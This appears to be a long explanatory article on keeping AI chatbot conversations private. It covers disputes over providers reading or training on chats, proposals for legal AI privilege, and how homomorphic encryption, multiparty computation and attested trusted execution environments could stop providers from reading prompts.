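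The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security machines without live web access. He also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on models in public use, not during internal evaluations. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*, which reports his remarks, lists what could still settle the question: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on data from them, and the agents' logs. If the pair had used only accounts that OpenAI excludes from training, OpenAI's case would be much stronger, but the pair would still have to take its word that the exclusion had worked.

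Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, ran into the same difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra had built the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic object mathematicians had long sought. Thom and a colleague had spent months discussing related problems with ChatGPT, and he was surprised that Astra used his approach, since most researchers favoured another. He asked OpenAI whether the chats had entered its training data and whether Astra could access them while it worked. An OpenAI researcher replied in one line that this had not happened, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026).

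After reading OpenAI's more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, Thom called that reply dishonest. He had turned off training on 29 June, but he could not tell from the setting what OpenAI had done with his earlier chats, or check whether it had worked for later ones. He does not claim to have proof, and has asked OpenAI to explain the basis for its denial. OpenAI had not publicly answered him by 10 September.

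### Why secret reading is hard to find

Joseph Perla, whose company TrustedRouter makes OpenAI-compatible software, had no such doubts about the Navier–Stokes case. In a remark that Smithsonian Magazine repeated, he said, "This is what all the labs do every day ..." The public evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. Nobody has shown in any of these cases that an employee secretly opened a conversation that the provider had promised not to open.

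But secret reading is much harder to discover than the other problems. Courts publish their rulings, and providers have to tell customers about new terms. Secret reading becomes public only if someone reveals it, or if the provider catches the person responsible and admits it.

The lack of proven cases is fairly good evidence against a large, organised programme. Such a programme would involve many people over a long time, so it would probably leak, as the Project Lily documents did even though OpenAI's policy permitted that work. The lack of cases is much weaker evidence against a single engineer opening one conversation out of curiosity, because the user would notice nothing and the provider might never have a reason to look for any trace the engineer left.

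## What is the argument for replacing promises with proof?

Because users would rarely find out that someone had secretly read their conversations, some security engineers and legal scholars argue that providers should give up the ability to read them. The argument has six steps:

1. People tell AI services unusually revealing things, and a few companies receive most of them.
2. If a provider can read a conversation, someone may eventually do so, by choice, by mistake, by breaking in or under a court order.
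3. Users can't detect a broken promise.
4. A provider can change its terms after it has received the data.
5. Providers can now remove their own ability to read conversations at a bearable cost.
6. Services that handle sensitive data should therefore offer this protection.

Advocates stress different steps of the argument. Apple argues that outsiders generally can't check a promise not to log data, and that the provider often can't reliably enforce it either. Tinfoil's founders dismiss legal contracts as "pinky promise" security in their launch announcement. They recommend protected hardware partly because running a model on one's own machines can be expensive and inconvenient. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-created Signal and later started the encrypted assistant Confer, has argued that chatbots invite people to confess. The legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz writes in *Meta AI's Incognito Chat*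 that providers who promise discretion must show that they "could not betray it even if they wanted to". Apple, Tinfoil and Confer all offer services meant to provide such proof, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

### How revealing the conversations are

People ask chatbots for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and few need cryptography to keep a recipe private. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. Only one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support, and about half said they never used a chatbot.

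But dull tasks often contain private information. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) analysed real conversations with commercial GPT models and found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation tasks and 16% of code-editing tasks. Someone who wants a hospital letter translated will probably paste in the whole letter. The paper also found that searching for identifying details would miss other sensitive material, such as accounts of sexual preferences or drug use. A provider would therefore find it hard to protect only the conversations that need it.

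Users also regard their chats as sensitive. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a larger share than for email or social media posts. Of these users, 47% discussed health with ChatGPT and 35.3% discussed their finances. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from close friends, parents or medical professionals. That figure is rough because DuckDuckGo, which markets its search engine on privacy, ran the survey itself and, according to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots*, used an online panel and did not weight the answers.

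A few companies hold most of these conversations. According to Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*, 44% of Pew's respondents used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 14% Meta AI. A single intrusion or court order can therefore affect a great many people, as the order to preserve ChatGPT logs did. Barczentewicz, in *Trustworthy privacy for AI*, expects the problem to grow, because AI agents may need access to people's email, messages and calendars to be really useful.

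### Whether contracts and regulators are enough

Contracts and fines already discourage providers from breaking their promises. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, found opacity in the industry but not "a landscape of abuse". Christakis recommends changes that would still let providers monitor conversations for safety and run a profitable business.

A law is a serious alternative because it can cover every provider, including those that would never give up access voluntarily, and can require clearer explanations. Stanford University (2025) describes privacy policies as convoluted documents that people have to accept if they want to use the service. Only 25% of people in DuckDuckGo's survey knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats, and plainer notices could probably raise that figure.

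Notices and fines are much less effective against logging errors and bribed employees, because the provider may never discover them. If the provider's systems can't expose users' text, protecting it doesn't depend on detecting an error or catching an offender.

Barczentewicz similarly argues that the hardware protections in Meta's private chatbot still have weaknesses, but that exploiting them takes a sophisticated attack. On an ordinary service, a routine subpoena or an employee with the right password can be enough to expose a conversation.

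### When the terms change

A provider can withdraw a technical protection as well as a promise. *AI Privilege*, an explainer from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, warns that companies could later weaken voluntary safeguards for business reasons or under government pressure.

Suppose the patient asks about the biopsy in March and the provider rewrites its terms in June. If the provider has kept the conversation, the new terms may allow it to use the March question in ways the patient never expected. If the service processed the question without exposing or storing it, the provider can change only what happens to later questions.

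Zero data retention protects old conversations equally well if the provider really deletes them, so the risk of changed terms is as much an argument for deletion as for proof. Proof adds a way to check that the deletion happens, and it can make a change visible. For example, Apple's devices send data only to servers running software listed in a public log, so Apple would have to list a weaker version before those devices would send data to servers running it.

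### What the provider gives up

Tinfoil's founders say their hardware adds little delay. The larger costs may lie in what the provider can no longer do with the conversations.

Engineers use logs to find out why a service has failed. Apple removed general-purpose logging and remote login from its private servers. It instead gives engineers a small set of measurements chosen in advance, with several layers of review to keep user data out of them. An engineer could learn from these that more requests are failing, but not which sentence in a patient's question caused a failure, so some faults will take longer to fix. The provider can still use test prompts or ask users to send in a conversation that went wrong.

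Training on conversations is harder to replace. Barczentewicz points out in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* that OpenAI might lose some of its ability to train new models on conversations, remember past chats or sell certain kinds of advertising. This is a sacrifice for a company that relies on consumer data. But OpenAI and Anthropic already exclude business data from training by default, so they can evidently run a service without training on every customer's data.

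Advertising might survive in a restricted form. Barczentewicz imagines sending a set of advertisements into the protected environment, choosing one there to fit the conversation, and releasing only approximate totals of how many people saw each. An advertiser would learn roughly how often its advertisement appeared, but not which users had asked about, for example, a biopsy. Clicks would be harder to handle because they take the user outside the protected environment.

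Users may also have to accept a weaker model. Tinfoil ran small open models at its launch, and when someone complained about this, one of its founders replied that Tinfoil wasn't competing with OpenAI or Google. A bank that wants both privacy and the best model would need the leading providers to adopt the technology themselves.

### Legal privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman has proposed a legal remedy called AI privilege. A privilege lets people keep certain communications out of court, such as a client's conversations with a lawyer. Barczentewicz quotes him as saying that conversations with an AI doctor or lawyer should have "as much protection as when you talk to" a human one.

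American law gives ordinary chatbot conversations no such protection. In February 2026, the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover documents a criminal defendant had generated with the AI service Claude. The defendant had a lawyer but had consulted Claude independently. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the court emphasised that users of publicly available AI systems generally lack a reasonable expectation of confidentiality. The International Center for Law & Economics reports that courts in two other cases protected AI-assisted work by people representing themselves, under a separate rule for material prepared for a lawsuit.

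A legal privilege covering chatbot conversations could matter a great deal to people who can't afford a lawyer. *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* examines whether the law could protect their requests for legal advice, at a time when many low-income people face eviction or deportation without adequate legal help.

But lawmakers would find a general privilege hard to define. As the International Center for Law & Economics explains, existing privileges usually protect a particular relationship in which a professional owes duties to a client, and AI providers owe no comparable duties. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to cover every conversation or only some, and how to handle fraud and threats of violence. People might also pass ordinary evidence through a chatbot to hide it from a court. Keeping a conversation from a judge is also hard to justify while the provider remains free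 to use it for training or advertising.

Even a broad privilege would mainly protect conversations from courts, and would not stop a software bug from showing the patient's question to a stranger. Technical protection could prevent that, but a government might order the provider to build in access to future conversations. Barczentewicz therefore thinks each remedy depends on the other. The law could forbid such an order, and a provider that had already given up access would have a stronger case for that law.

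### Whether people hold back

Advocates also expect proof to benefit users who never suffer a breach. Barczentewicz is concerned that a person who doesn't feel safe asking an AI assistant about a worrying symptom may not ask. This is plausible, but the best evidence on self-censorship is about government surveillance and dates from before chatbots became popular.

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of its online surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, between January 2012 and August 2014. Average views fell from about 2.78 million a month before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of nearly a fifth. Readership might have been declining anyway, so Penney also fitted a statistical model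 to separate the existing trend from any sudden change in June 2013. It estimated an immediate loss of 995,085 views, over 30% of May's total.

Penney had no true control group, because online surveillance could affect everyone. Other events could also have contributed, such as the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013, which may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations. But Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, also found a decline in privacy-sensitive searches in Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries.

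*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, by contrast, tracked web searches, browsing and the use of privacy tools from May 2013 to January 2014 and found that people's behaviour had hardly changed. These results may be compatible, since people can avoid a few subjects that feel risky without changing their general habits.

The evidence about chatbots is weaker. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental-health consultation in which they had to say whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor online and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, and people in the online-doctor group tended to think they were talking to a machine. The experiment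 also didn't separate the fear that someone would read their answers from other reasons for holding back, such as doubts about the chatbot's competence or a wish for human sympathy.

Tran and colleagues' survey suggests that if users censor themselves, they do so only partly. On average, respondents doubted that their chats would stay private, yet nearly half had discussed their health. But the survey included only ChatGPT users, so it missed people who avoided ChatGPT entirely, and it couldn't show what users had left out. For example, a patient might ask about a biopsy without mentioning a history of drug use that affects the answer.

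### Whether proof would encourage oversharing

A stronger guarantee could also make people too trusting. McCall, Carreira and colleagues (2026), in *You do understand that people don't trust technology?*, tested explanations of trusted execution environments on 966 American adults, using imagined medical studies and smart-home devices. In one of their two surveys, 80.3% of people who received an explanation said the technology made their data feel definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3% of those who did not. In the other survey, people correctly answered 86.5% of questions about the technology's abilities, but only 71.5% of those about its limits. Giving people a page of frequently asked questions made some answers about the limits worse.

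Feeling safer didn't make people noticeably more willing to take part in the medical study or buy the device. In the survey that compared different explanations, only 20% to 22.4% said they were definitely willing, depending on the scenario. Some worried about problems the hardware can't solve, such as researchers with legitimate access sharing the data. This suggests proof might not greatly increase use of a service, but the research didn't test how much people would confide once they used it.

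A simple assurance can affect how comfortable people feel. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had participants talk to a chatbot that introduced itself either as a companion who would remember them or as a stranger who wouldn't. When the first conversation was about loneliness and lost relationships, participants felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger. When they talked about hobbies first, the difference was not significant. The researchers logged everything participants wrote, for debugging and word counts, and although they did not inspect the content, participants couldn't have known from the chat that it was being logged.

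Oversharing is already a risk with ordinary promises. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study of health consultations with AI in which many people disclosed personal information despite their privacy concerns, partly because they believed, sometimes wrongly, that the AI would keep it confidential. Withholding better protection wouldn't correct that belief. Providers could reduce the risk by explaining exactly what their protection doesn't cover, although McCall and colleagues' results show that this is difficult to do well.

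### Why a provider might want proof

A provider that can't read its users' conversations has less data to lose in a breach or hand over in a lawsuit. Barczentewicz reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said during the dispute with the New York Times that the company's long-term plans included encryption that would make chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI".

Proof can also help win customers. One commenter at Tanya's launch, who worked for a company that sold software with AI features to small and medium-sized businesses, said buyers' first questions on any sales call included how the AI used their data and who had access to it. A hospital or bank has to answer the same questions for its regulator, and evidence it can check may be easier to defend than a supplier's assurance.

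The same hardware can protect the provider's own secrets. If a company installs its model on a customer's machines, the customer might copy the weights, which are often the most valuable thing the company owns. A trusted execution environment can keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the protected area, so the customer can use the model but not copy it. Tinfoil's founders said in 2025 that Google was working with Nvidia to supply Gemini to regulated industries this way, to protect the weights and give customers more privacy.

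These incentives are strongest for companies that charge businesses for their models. A company that offers a free chatbot has more reason to keep access to conversations, because it may want to train on them or use them to sell advertising. Meta launched Incognito Chat even though it earns most of its money from advertising, but the feature is a separate option, so Meta can still learn from other conversations.

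## Can a server answer a prompt it never decrypts?

A provider gives up access to a prompt most completely by never decrypting it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), unlike an ordinary cipher, lets the server do arithmetic on the encrypted prompt and return an encrypted reply that only the holder of the secret key can read.

### Adding numbers the server can't see

Suppose a user wants a server to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. The user picks two secret numbers at random, 57 and 81, then adds the first to 12 and the second to 30, keeping only the last two digits of each sum (this is called arithmetic modulo 100). So 12 becomes 69, and 30 becomes 11 because 30 + 81 is 111. The server adds 69 and 11 and returns 80. The user subtracts both secret numbers, 138 in total, and gets −58, which is 42 modulo 100.

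The server learns nothing from 69. The user could have picked any secret number from 0 to 99, so 69 could equally well hide any other number in that range.

The method fails when the server multiplies. The server gets 69 × 11 = 759, or 59 modulo 100, while the right answer is 360, or 60. It has calculated (12 + 57) × (30 + 81), which equals 12 × 30 + 12 × 81 + 57 × 30 + 57 × 81. The user can remove the last term using the secret numbers alone. But the two middle terms each multiply a secret number by an original one, so the user needs the original numbers to remove them. In a long calculation, the user would also need every intermediate result, and might as well do the whole calculation themselves.

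The toy scheme saves the user no work even for addition, because to get the sum of a million numbers, the user has to add up a million secret numbers. In a real scheme, the user can decrypt the result with one secret key, however much work the server has done.

### Multiplication, noise and bootstrapping

Most recent FHE systems for machine learning use a scheme called CKKS, which supports approximate addition and multiplication of decimal numbers. Like similar schemes, it hides each value partly by adding a small random error, called noise. A little noise is harmless, but it grows as the server calculates.

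Suppose noise has turned 12 into 12.01 and 30 into 30.02, and the user rounds the decrypted result to a whole number. Adding them gives 42.03, which rounds correctly to 42. Multiplying them gives about 360.54, which rounds to 361 instead of 360. Real schemes start with a much larger margin for error, but a language model performs long chains of multiplications and would eventually exceed it.

The remedy is bootstrapping, which refreshes a ciphertext before the noise ruins it. In outline, the server runs the decryption procedure while everything stays encrypted, using an encrypted copy of the user's secret key. This removes the old noise and produces a new ciphertext of the same number, not the number itself. The server can then continue calculating until it has to bootstrap again.

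Decryption is itself a long calculation, and the server has to perform it on ciphertexts much larger than the data inside them. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) note that several earlier studies found that bootstrapping accounted for most of the overhead of running a model this way.

### Why non-linear steps cost so much

Much of a language model's work suits FHE quite well because it consists of multiplying the encrypted input by the model's weights, which the server can keep in plaintext, and adding up the results. Between these steps, the model applies non-linear functions, which suit FHE less well. ReLU, for example, replaces every negative number with zero. An ordinary program checks each number's sign, but a server working on ciphertext can't. Softmax, which turns a list of attention scores into proportions that determine how much each token influences the result, needs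 exponentials and division.

CKKS offers only addition and multiplication, so engineers replace other functions, such as the exponential, with polynomials. When *x* is small, the exponential of *x* is close to 1 + *x* + *x*²/2. This polynomial is almost exact at 0.1, but at 5 it gives 18.5 instead of about 148. A longer polynomial would be accurate over a wider range, but it needs more multiplications, which add noise and so require more bootstrapping. Themis, the system in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), controls the range of its inputs partly to allow shorter polynomials.

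Even finding the largest number in a list takes a lot of computation, because the server has to compare encrypted numbers in pairs and bootstrap many times. Softmax normally begins with this step to keep the numbers from getting too large. Huang and colleagues tested a system that uses a fixed constant instead of the maximum. According to earlier work they cite, such changes reduce the accuracy of the language model BERT-base by only 0.2 to 0.4%.

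*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 systems that had run language models on encrypted prompts, the largest with eight billion weights. Earlier surveys of privacy technology had therefore been too pessimistic when they concluded that FHE couldn't feasibly handle the non-linear functions in modern models. But only a fifth of the systems kept the whole prompt encrypted and ran a standard model without retraining or altering it.

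### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a start-up that grew out of a cryptography lab in Leuven, Belgium, put Bel-0, an encrypted chatbot, online for anyone to try. Bel-0 runs Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. The user's device encrypts the question, and the server runs all 32 layers of the model on ciphertext. The server also chooses each token of the answer under encryption, according to *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* (Faisal, 2026).

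In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, the company's chief executive, De Poorter (2026), calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data. Al Badawi and colleagues' survey shows that researchers had already run models of about this size on encrypted data. Bel-0's clearer advances are its speed and public availability.

It starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second. Belfort's *Current limitations*, a chapter of the company's white paper, gives a more exact figure of 1.7. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens, or a little under 400 words, takes nearly five minutes. Faisal reports that the same model runs about 70 times faster without encryption, which would cut the wait to about four seconds.

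The encryption hardly changes the answers. In a test covering 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model about 85 times (0.028%). The model's ability is a bigger limitation, since Belfort concedes that it falls far short of today's best models in reasoning and knowledge.

Bel-0 also limits prompts to 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so the patient with the biopsy report could ask what "atypical cells" means but couldn't paste in the full report. The question and answer together can't exceed 513 tokens, because the encrypted key-value cache grows with every token and has to stay in the GPUs' memory. Bel-0 keeps no history, so the patient would have to restate the context in any follow-up question.

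The difference in cost is larger than the difference in speed. An ordinary server answers many people at once on the same GPUs, whereas Bel-0 uses all eight for one request at a time. Belfort estimates that if several users shared a GPU, Bel-0 could produce 2,800 tokens per dollar. Faisal gives 5.6 million tokens per dollar for the same model without encryption, which is 2,000 times as many. Faisal also reports a ratio of "more than 600", which doesn't match these figures. At Belfort's estimated rate, a 500-token answer would cost about 18 cents, compared with less than a hundredth of a cent without encryption.

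### The key that everyone shares

On the demo page, Belfort invites people to ask "what you'd never tell the cloud", suggests lab results and family history as subjects, and says that only the user can read the answer. It also tells them not to submit real sensitive data. The warning is justified because all users of the preview share one secret key. Faisal reports that Belfort stores this key on its own servers. Belfort has also published the seed, a starting value that anyone can use to regenerate the key.

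The computation is still encrypted. The program that runs the model doesn't need the secret key, because it uses separate evaluation keys to multiply and bootstrap ciphertexts without reading them. But Belfort receives every encrypted question and also has the secret key, so an employee could copy a question and decrypt it outside the program. Anyone else who obtained the ciphertext could do the same. For now, users have only Belfort's word that nobody does this, as they would with an ordinary chatbot.

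Belfort chose a shared key for convenience. Each secret key requires its own evaluation keys, which take up about 45 GB, and Faisal reports that generating a user's keys takes about an hour. The user would then have to upload them once, which would take another hour at 100 megabits per second. After that, a question and a 100-token answer require only about 1.4 MB of traffic.

Testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans for each user or organisation to generate a key on its own device in future releases. De Poorter's statement that "only the user holds the key" would be true of those releases but not of the public preview.

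### Splitting the prompt between servers

Secure multiparty computation avoids much of this heavy arithmetic by dividing the prompt between servers that different organisations control. In the toy example, the user still sends 69 to server A, but now also sends 43 to server B. The two numbers add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100, but each looks random by itself. The user likewise splits 30 into 11 for server A and 19 for server B. Server A adds its numbers and gets 80, server B gets 62, and the user adds the two results to get 142, or 42 modulo 100. The user no longer has to keep track of the secret numbers, because server B does that.

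To multiply, the servers have to communicate with each other. Before the question arrives, they receive shares of three numbers, for example 4, 9 and their product, 36. Neither server knows these numbers. The servers then jointly compute and reveal two differences, 12 − 4 = 8 and 30 − 9 = 21. These reveal nothing about 12 or 30 as long as 4 and 9 were random and stay secret. The product they want, 12 × 30, equals (4 + 8) × (9 + 21), or 36 + 4 × 21 + 8 × 9 + 8 × 21. Each server can calculate its share of that sum because it knows 8 and 21 and holds shares of 4, 9 and 36. The shares add up to 360, or 60 modulo 100, which is the answer the first toy example couldn't produce.

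This only works if the servers don't collude. If A and B compare their numbers, they recover the prompt immediately, and the user couldn't tell. Huang and colleagues point out that collusion is hard to rule out when the servers are in the same place, and even harder when one provider controls them all. A provider would therefore need an independent partner, preferably one that the same manager, intruder or court couldn't easily reach.

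That independence slows the system down because the servers have to exchange messages over a longer distance. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a message and its reply took 0.02 milliseconds on a local network and 70 milliseconds on a wide-area one. For a calculation that needed 1,000 such exchanges in a row, the servers would wait 0.02 seconds on the local network and 70 seconds on the wide-area one. Non-linear functions cause most of these exchanges, so they are a bottleneck here as well.

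A newer technique, function secret sharing, prepares most of the non-linear work in advance. The servers receive keys before the question arrives, which let them evaluate functions with far fewer messages. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) used it to run BERT-large on a 128-token input in about 3 seconds, down from 4 with the best earlier system. BERT-large, a 2018 model that analyses text instead of writing it, is less than a twentieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B, yet the servers still exchanged about 2.4 GB of data and used up 37 GB of keys.

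The user needs a new set of keys for the next question. If the user in the toy example had hidden both 12 and 30 with the same secret number, 57, the server would have received 69 and 87 and could have worked out that one hidden number was 18 larger than the other. For the same reason, Ma and colleagues use a new random mask for every value in the model.

Ma and colleagues also assume that an honest dealer creates the keys. A dealer who kept a copy of the masks could uncover the prompt with the help of either server. The researchers also assume by default that the model's weights are public. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic would not want to give its weights to an independent partner, so it would have to split them between the servers too.

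Multiparty systems have also run larger models. *FESC* (2026) cites an earlier paper on the PUMA system titled "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes". A faster network would shorten such waits but would not necessarily lower the cost. Huang and colleagues found that the total volume of messages largely determines the cost of multiparty computation under current cloud pricing, which charges by the amount of data sent.

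In *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi describe the basic choice as heavy computation with FHE or heavy communication with interactive methods. With FHE, a single company can run the service, so users don't have to trust two companies not to collude. Multiparty computation can return answers sooner if the servers have enough bandwidth and storage.

### What the server can still see and change

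Neither method hides that someone has asked a question. Belfort acknowledges that its server can detect when a request arrives, which network address it comes from and how large it is. Ma and colleagues' system exposes the dimensions of the calculation to the servers but prevents these from revealing the masks. A service could disguise the length of prompts by padding them all to the same size, but it would then have to run computationally intensive encrypted operations on the padding. Timing and message size can reveal more than users might expect, which is a problem for hardware-based services too.

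Users also have to trust the software on their own device, which sees the prompt before encrypting it and holds the key. On a chatbot website, the provider normally supplies this software, so a dishonest provider could send a version that leaks the prompt. The prompt's secrecy also depends on the mathematical assumptions behind the encryption.

Encryption also doesn't guarantee that the server computes the answer correctly. The server could run a smaller, cheaper model on the patient's question and return a valid encryption of a worse answer. Belfort says that Bel-0 can't prevent this, and that conventional AI services don't offer proof of correct computation either. Ma and colleagues likewise assume that their servers follow the protocol, even if one of them tries to learn about the data. Other researchers have designed multiparty systems that withstand servers that break the protocol.

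*Maverick* (2026) presents a way to keep the prompt private and check the answer. The user's computer delegates the model's matrix–vector multiplications to an untrusted server and verifies the results. In a CPU-only test, the user's computer produced the first verified token about twice as fast as it could by running the whole model itself. The researchers also ran Llama 4, a model far too large for either of their test computers to run alone.

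The design needs a good internet connection. The server sent about 13.8 MB per token to the computer without a GPU, so a 500-token answer would require nearly 7 GB. The researchers' gigabit-per-second link delivered each token's data in 0.12 seconds, but a patient using a phone on a mobile network would wait much longer and might use up a monthly data allowance.

### How quickly the cost is falling

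FHE has quickly become much faster, partly because researchers moved the work to GPUs. In *EncryptedLLM* (2025), a GPU ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, more than 200 times faster than a CPU. In 2026 several groups reported times for models with seven or eight billion weights. Park, Park and colleagues reported theirs in January, in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*.

| System | Model | GPUs | Time |
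|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, January 2026 | Llama 2 7B | Eight RTX 4090s | 85 seconds for the input, then 33 seconds per token |
| Themis, September 2026 | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | About 6 minutes for a 128-token input |
| Bel-0, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight B200s | 4.8 seconds to the first token, then 0.6 seconds per token |

The time per token fell by a factor of more than 50 between January and November. Some of the gain came from hardware, because the B200 is a far more powerful and expensive chip than the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Software also improved a great deal. On the same GPU, with the same model and input, Themis was 4.5 times as fast as an earlier system, THOR, which took over 27 minutes. *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically works out how to divide an encrypted model among several GPUs, whether consumer cards or data-centre chips.

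In a survey that first appeared in May 2026, Al Badawi and colleagues estimated that encrypted models ran roughly 10,000 times slower than unencrypted ones, and judged them impractical for many uses where a person is waiting for the answer. Bel-0 has since narrowed the gap considerably. It is still too slow for comfortable conversation, but a hospital could use a future version to classify short notes overnight, once it had its own key.

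Huang and colleagues expect future hardware to favour FHE over multiparty computation, because processors usually improve faster than networks. But they found that FHE handles long inputs less well than one of the main types of multiparty computation, and people increasingly give chatbots whole documents to read.

Belfort plans a 2027 release of Bel-1, a model with 27 billion weights that it is designing for encrypted computation. It also intends to build dedicated chips, and aims by 2029 to make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. That is an easier target than matching the price of an ordinary hosted service, because a company that buys its own GPUs often leaves them idle. Today, a provider that wants to run a much larger model privately at conversational speed has to decrypt the prompt inside protected hardware.

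## How can a server prove what software it is running?

In confidential computing, a server processes a plaintext prompt inside a trusted execution environment, which runs at close to normal speed and prevents the machine's operator from reading the prompt. But a patient who wants to ask about a biopsy can't inspect the server, and a dishonest operator could claim to use protected hardware while running ordinary software on an ordinary machine. The hardware therefore has to produce evidence that the patient's phone can check before sending the question.

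### Keeping the operator out of the memory

On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, can read all of the virtual machines' memory. Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) prevent this by creating confidential virtual machines.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that the processor gives each confidential virtual machine its own temporary key. A circuit on the processor chip encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory and decrypts everything it reads back. The biopsy question is plaintext inside the processor and ciphertext in the server's memory chips. If an administrator uses the hypervisor to copy that memory, the copy is unreadable. The processor also stops the hypervisor from altering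 or rearranging the memory, because such changes could make the software inside misbehave.

An older Intel technology, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found TDX considerably easier to use for complex AI software. But TDX adds the virtual machine's entire operating system to the trusted computing base, so a flaw in the operating system could expose the prompt.

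### Measuring the software

Encrypted memory doesn't keep prompts private if the software inside it sends them to the operator. The patient's phone needs to check which software is running, so the server takes a measurement of the software as the virtual machine starts. It does this by running the software through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length.

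Even a tiny change to the input produces a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the measurement identifies one exact version of the software.

The measurement covers only what the server hashes at startup. A model's weights usually load from disk later, so the processor doesn't measure them. According to its *Attestation architecture*, Tinfoil addresses this by publishing a hash of the weights in a configuration file and having the protected software reject any weights that don't match. Similarly, if the program reads a "save prompts" setting from an unmeasured file, the operator can switch it on without changing the measurement.

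### The signed report

A dishonest server could send a false measurement, so the phone needs a report signed by the server's processor. Each processor has a secret signing key that its maker has certified.

Remote attestation begins when the phone sends the server a fresh random number. The software inside the confidential virtual machine creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a matching private key, which decrypts the message and stays in protected memory. The software gives the random number and the public key to the processor. The processor returns a signed report that contains both, along with the measurement and the security patch level, which shows how up to date the processor's firmware is.

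The phone then checks each part of the report.

| What the phone checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|
| The signatures lead back to the chip maker's certificate | The operator writes a false report on an ordinary computer and signs it with a homemade key |
| The random number is the one the phone just sent | The operator reuses an old report from a machine whose private key an intruder has since stolen |
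| The patch level is recent enough | A genuine processor runs firmware with a known flaw that exposes protected memory |
| Debugging is off | The operator runs the right software in a mode that lets outsiders watch it |
| The measurement matches approved software | A genuine, fully patched processor runs a program that saves prompts |
| The public key is the one the phone will use | The operator shows a report from a protected machine but collects the prompt on another |

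If every check passes, the phone encrypts the question to the public key in the report. The load balancers and other machines along the way pass on ciphertext.

A genuine report does not protect patients if their phones encrypt questions with the wrong public key. Suppose the operator runs one protected machine and forwards its reports to every patient, but hands out an ordinary server's public key. The signature and measurement would pass the phones' checks, but the ordinary server could read the questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic avoid this by including the public key in the signed report, so that only software in the protected machine can decrypt the message. The phone still relies on that software to keep the private key secret, which is another reason to inspect it.

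They also describe an alternative for organisations that run their own key service. A hospital could encrypt its records and let the key service release the decryption key only to a machine that presents an acceptable report. But anyone who can edit the service's rules could release the key to another machine. The hospital would also have to remove old software versions from its approved list. Otherwise an attacker could start a version with a known flaw, get the key and exploit the flaw to read the records.

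In Biderman and colleagues' prototype, attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat, including the time for requests to Microsoft's and Nvidia's checking services. Encrypting and decrypting the messages afterwards added only milliseconds.

A company can install all this hardware and still read prompts. In one design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss, the service provider decrypts each prompt before forwarding it to the protected machine. This design can still keep a model's weights secret, and the system's owner might truthfully call it confidential computing. The hardware protects the patient's question only if the phone encrypts it to a key that exists solely inside the protected machine.

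### Bringing in the GPU

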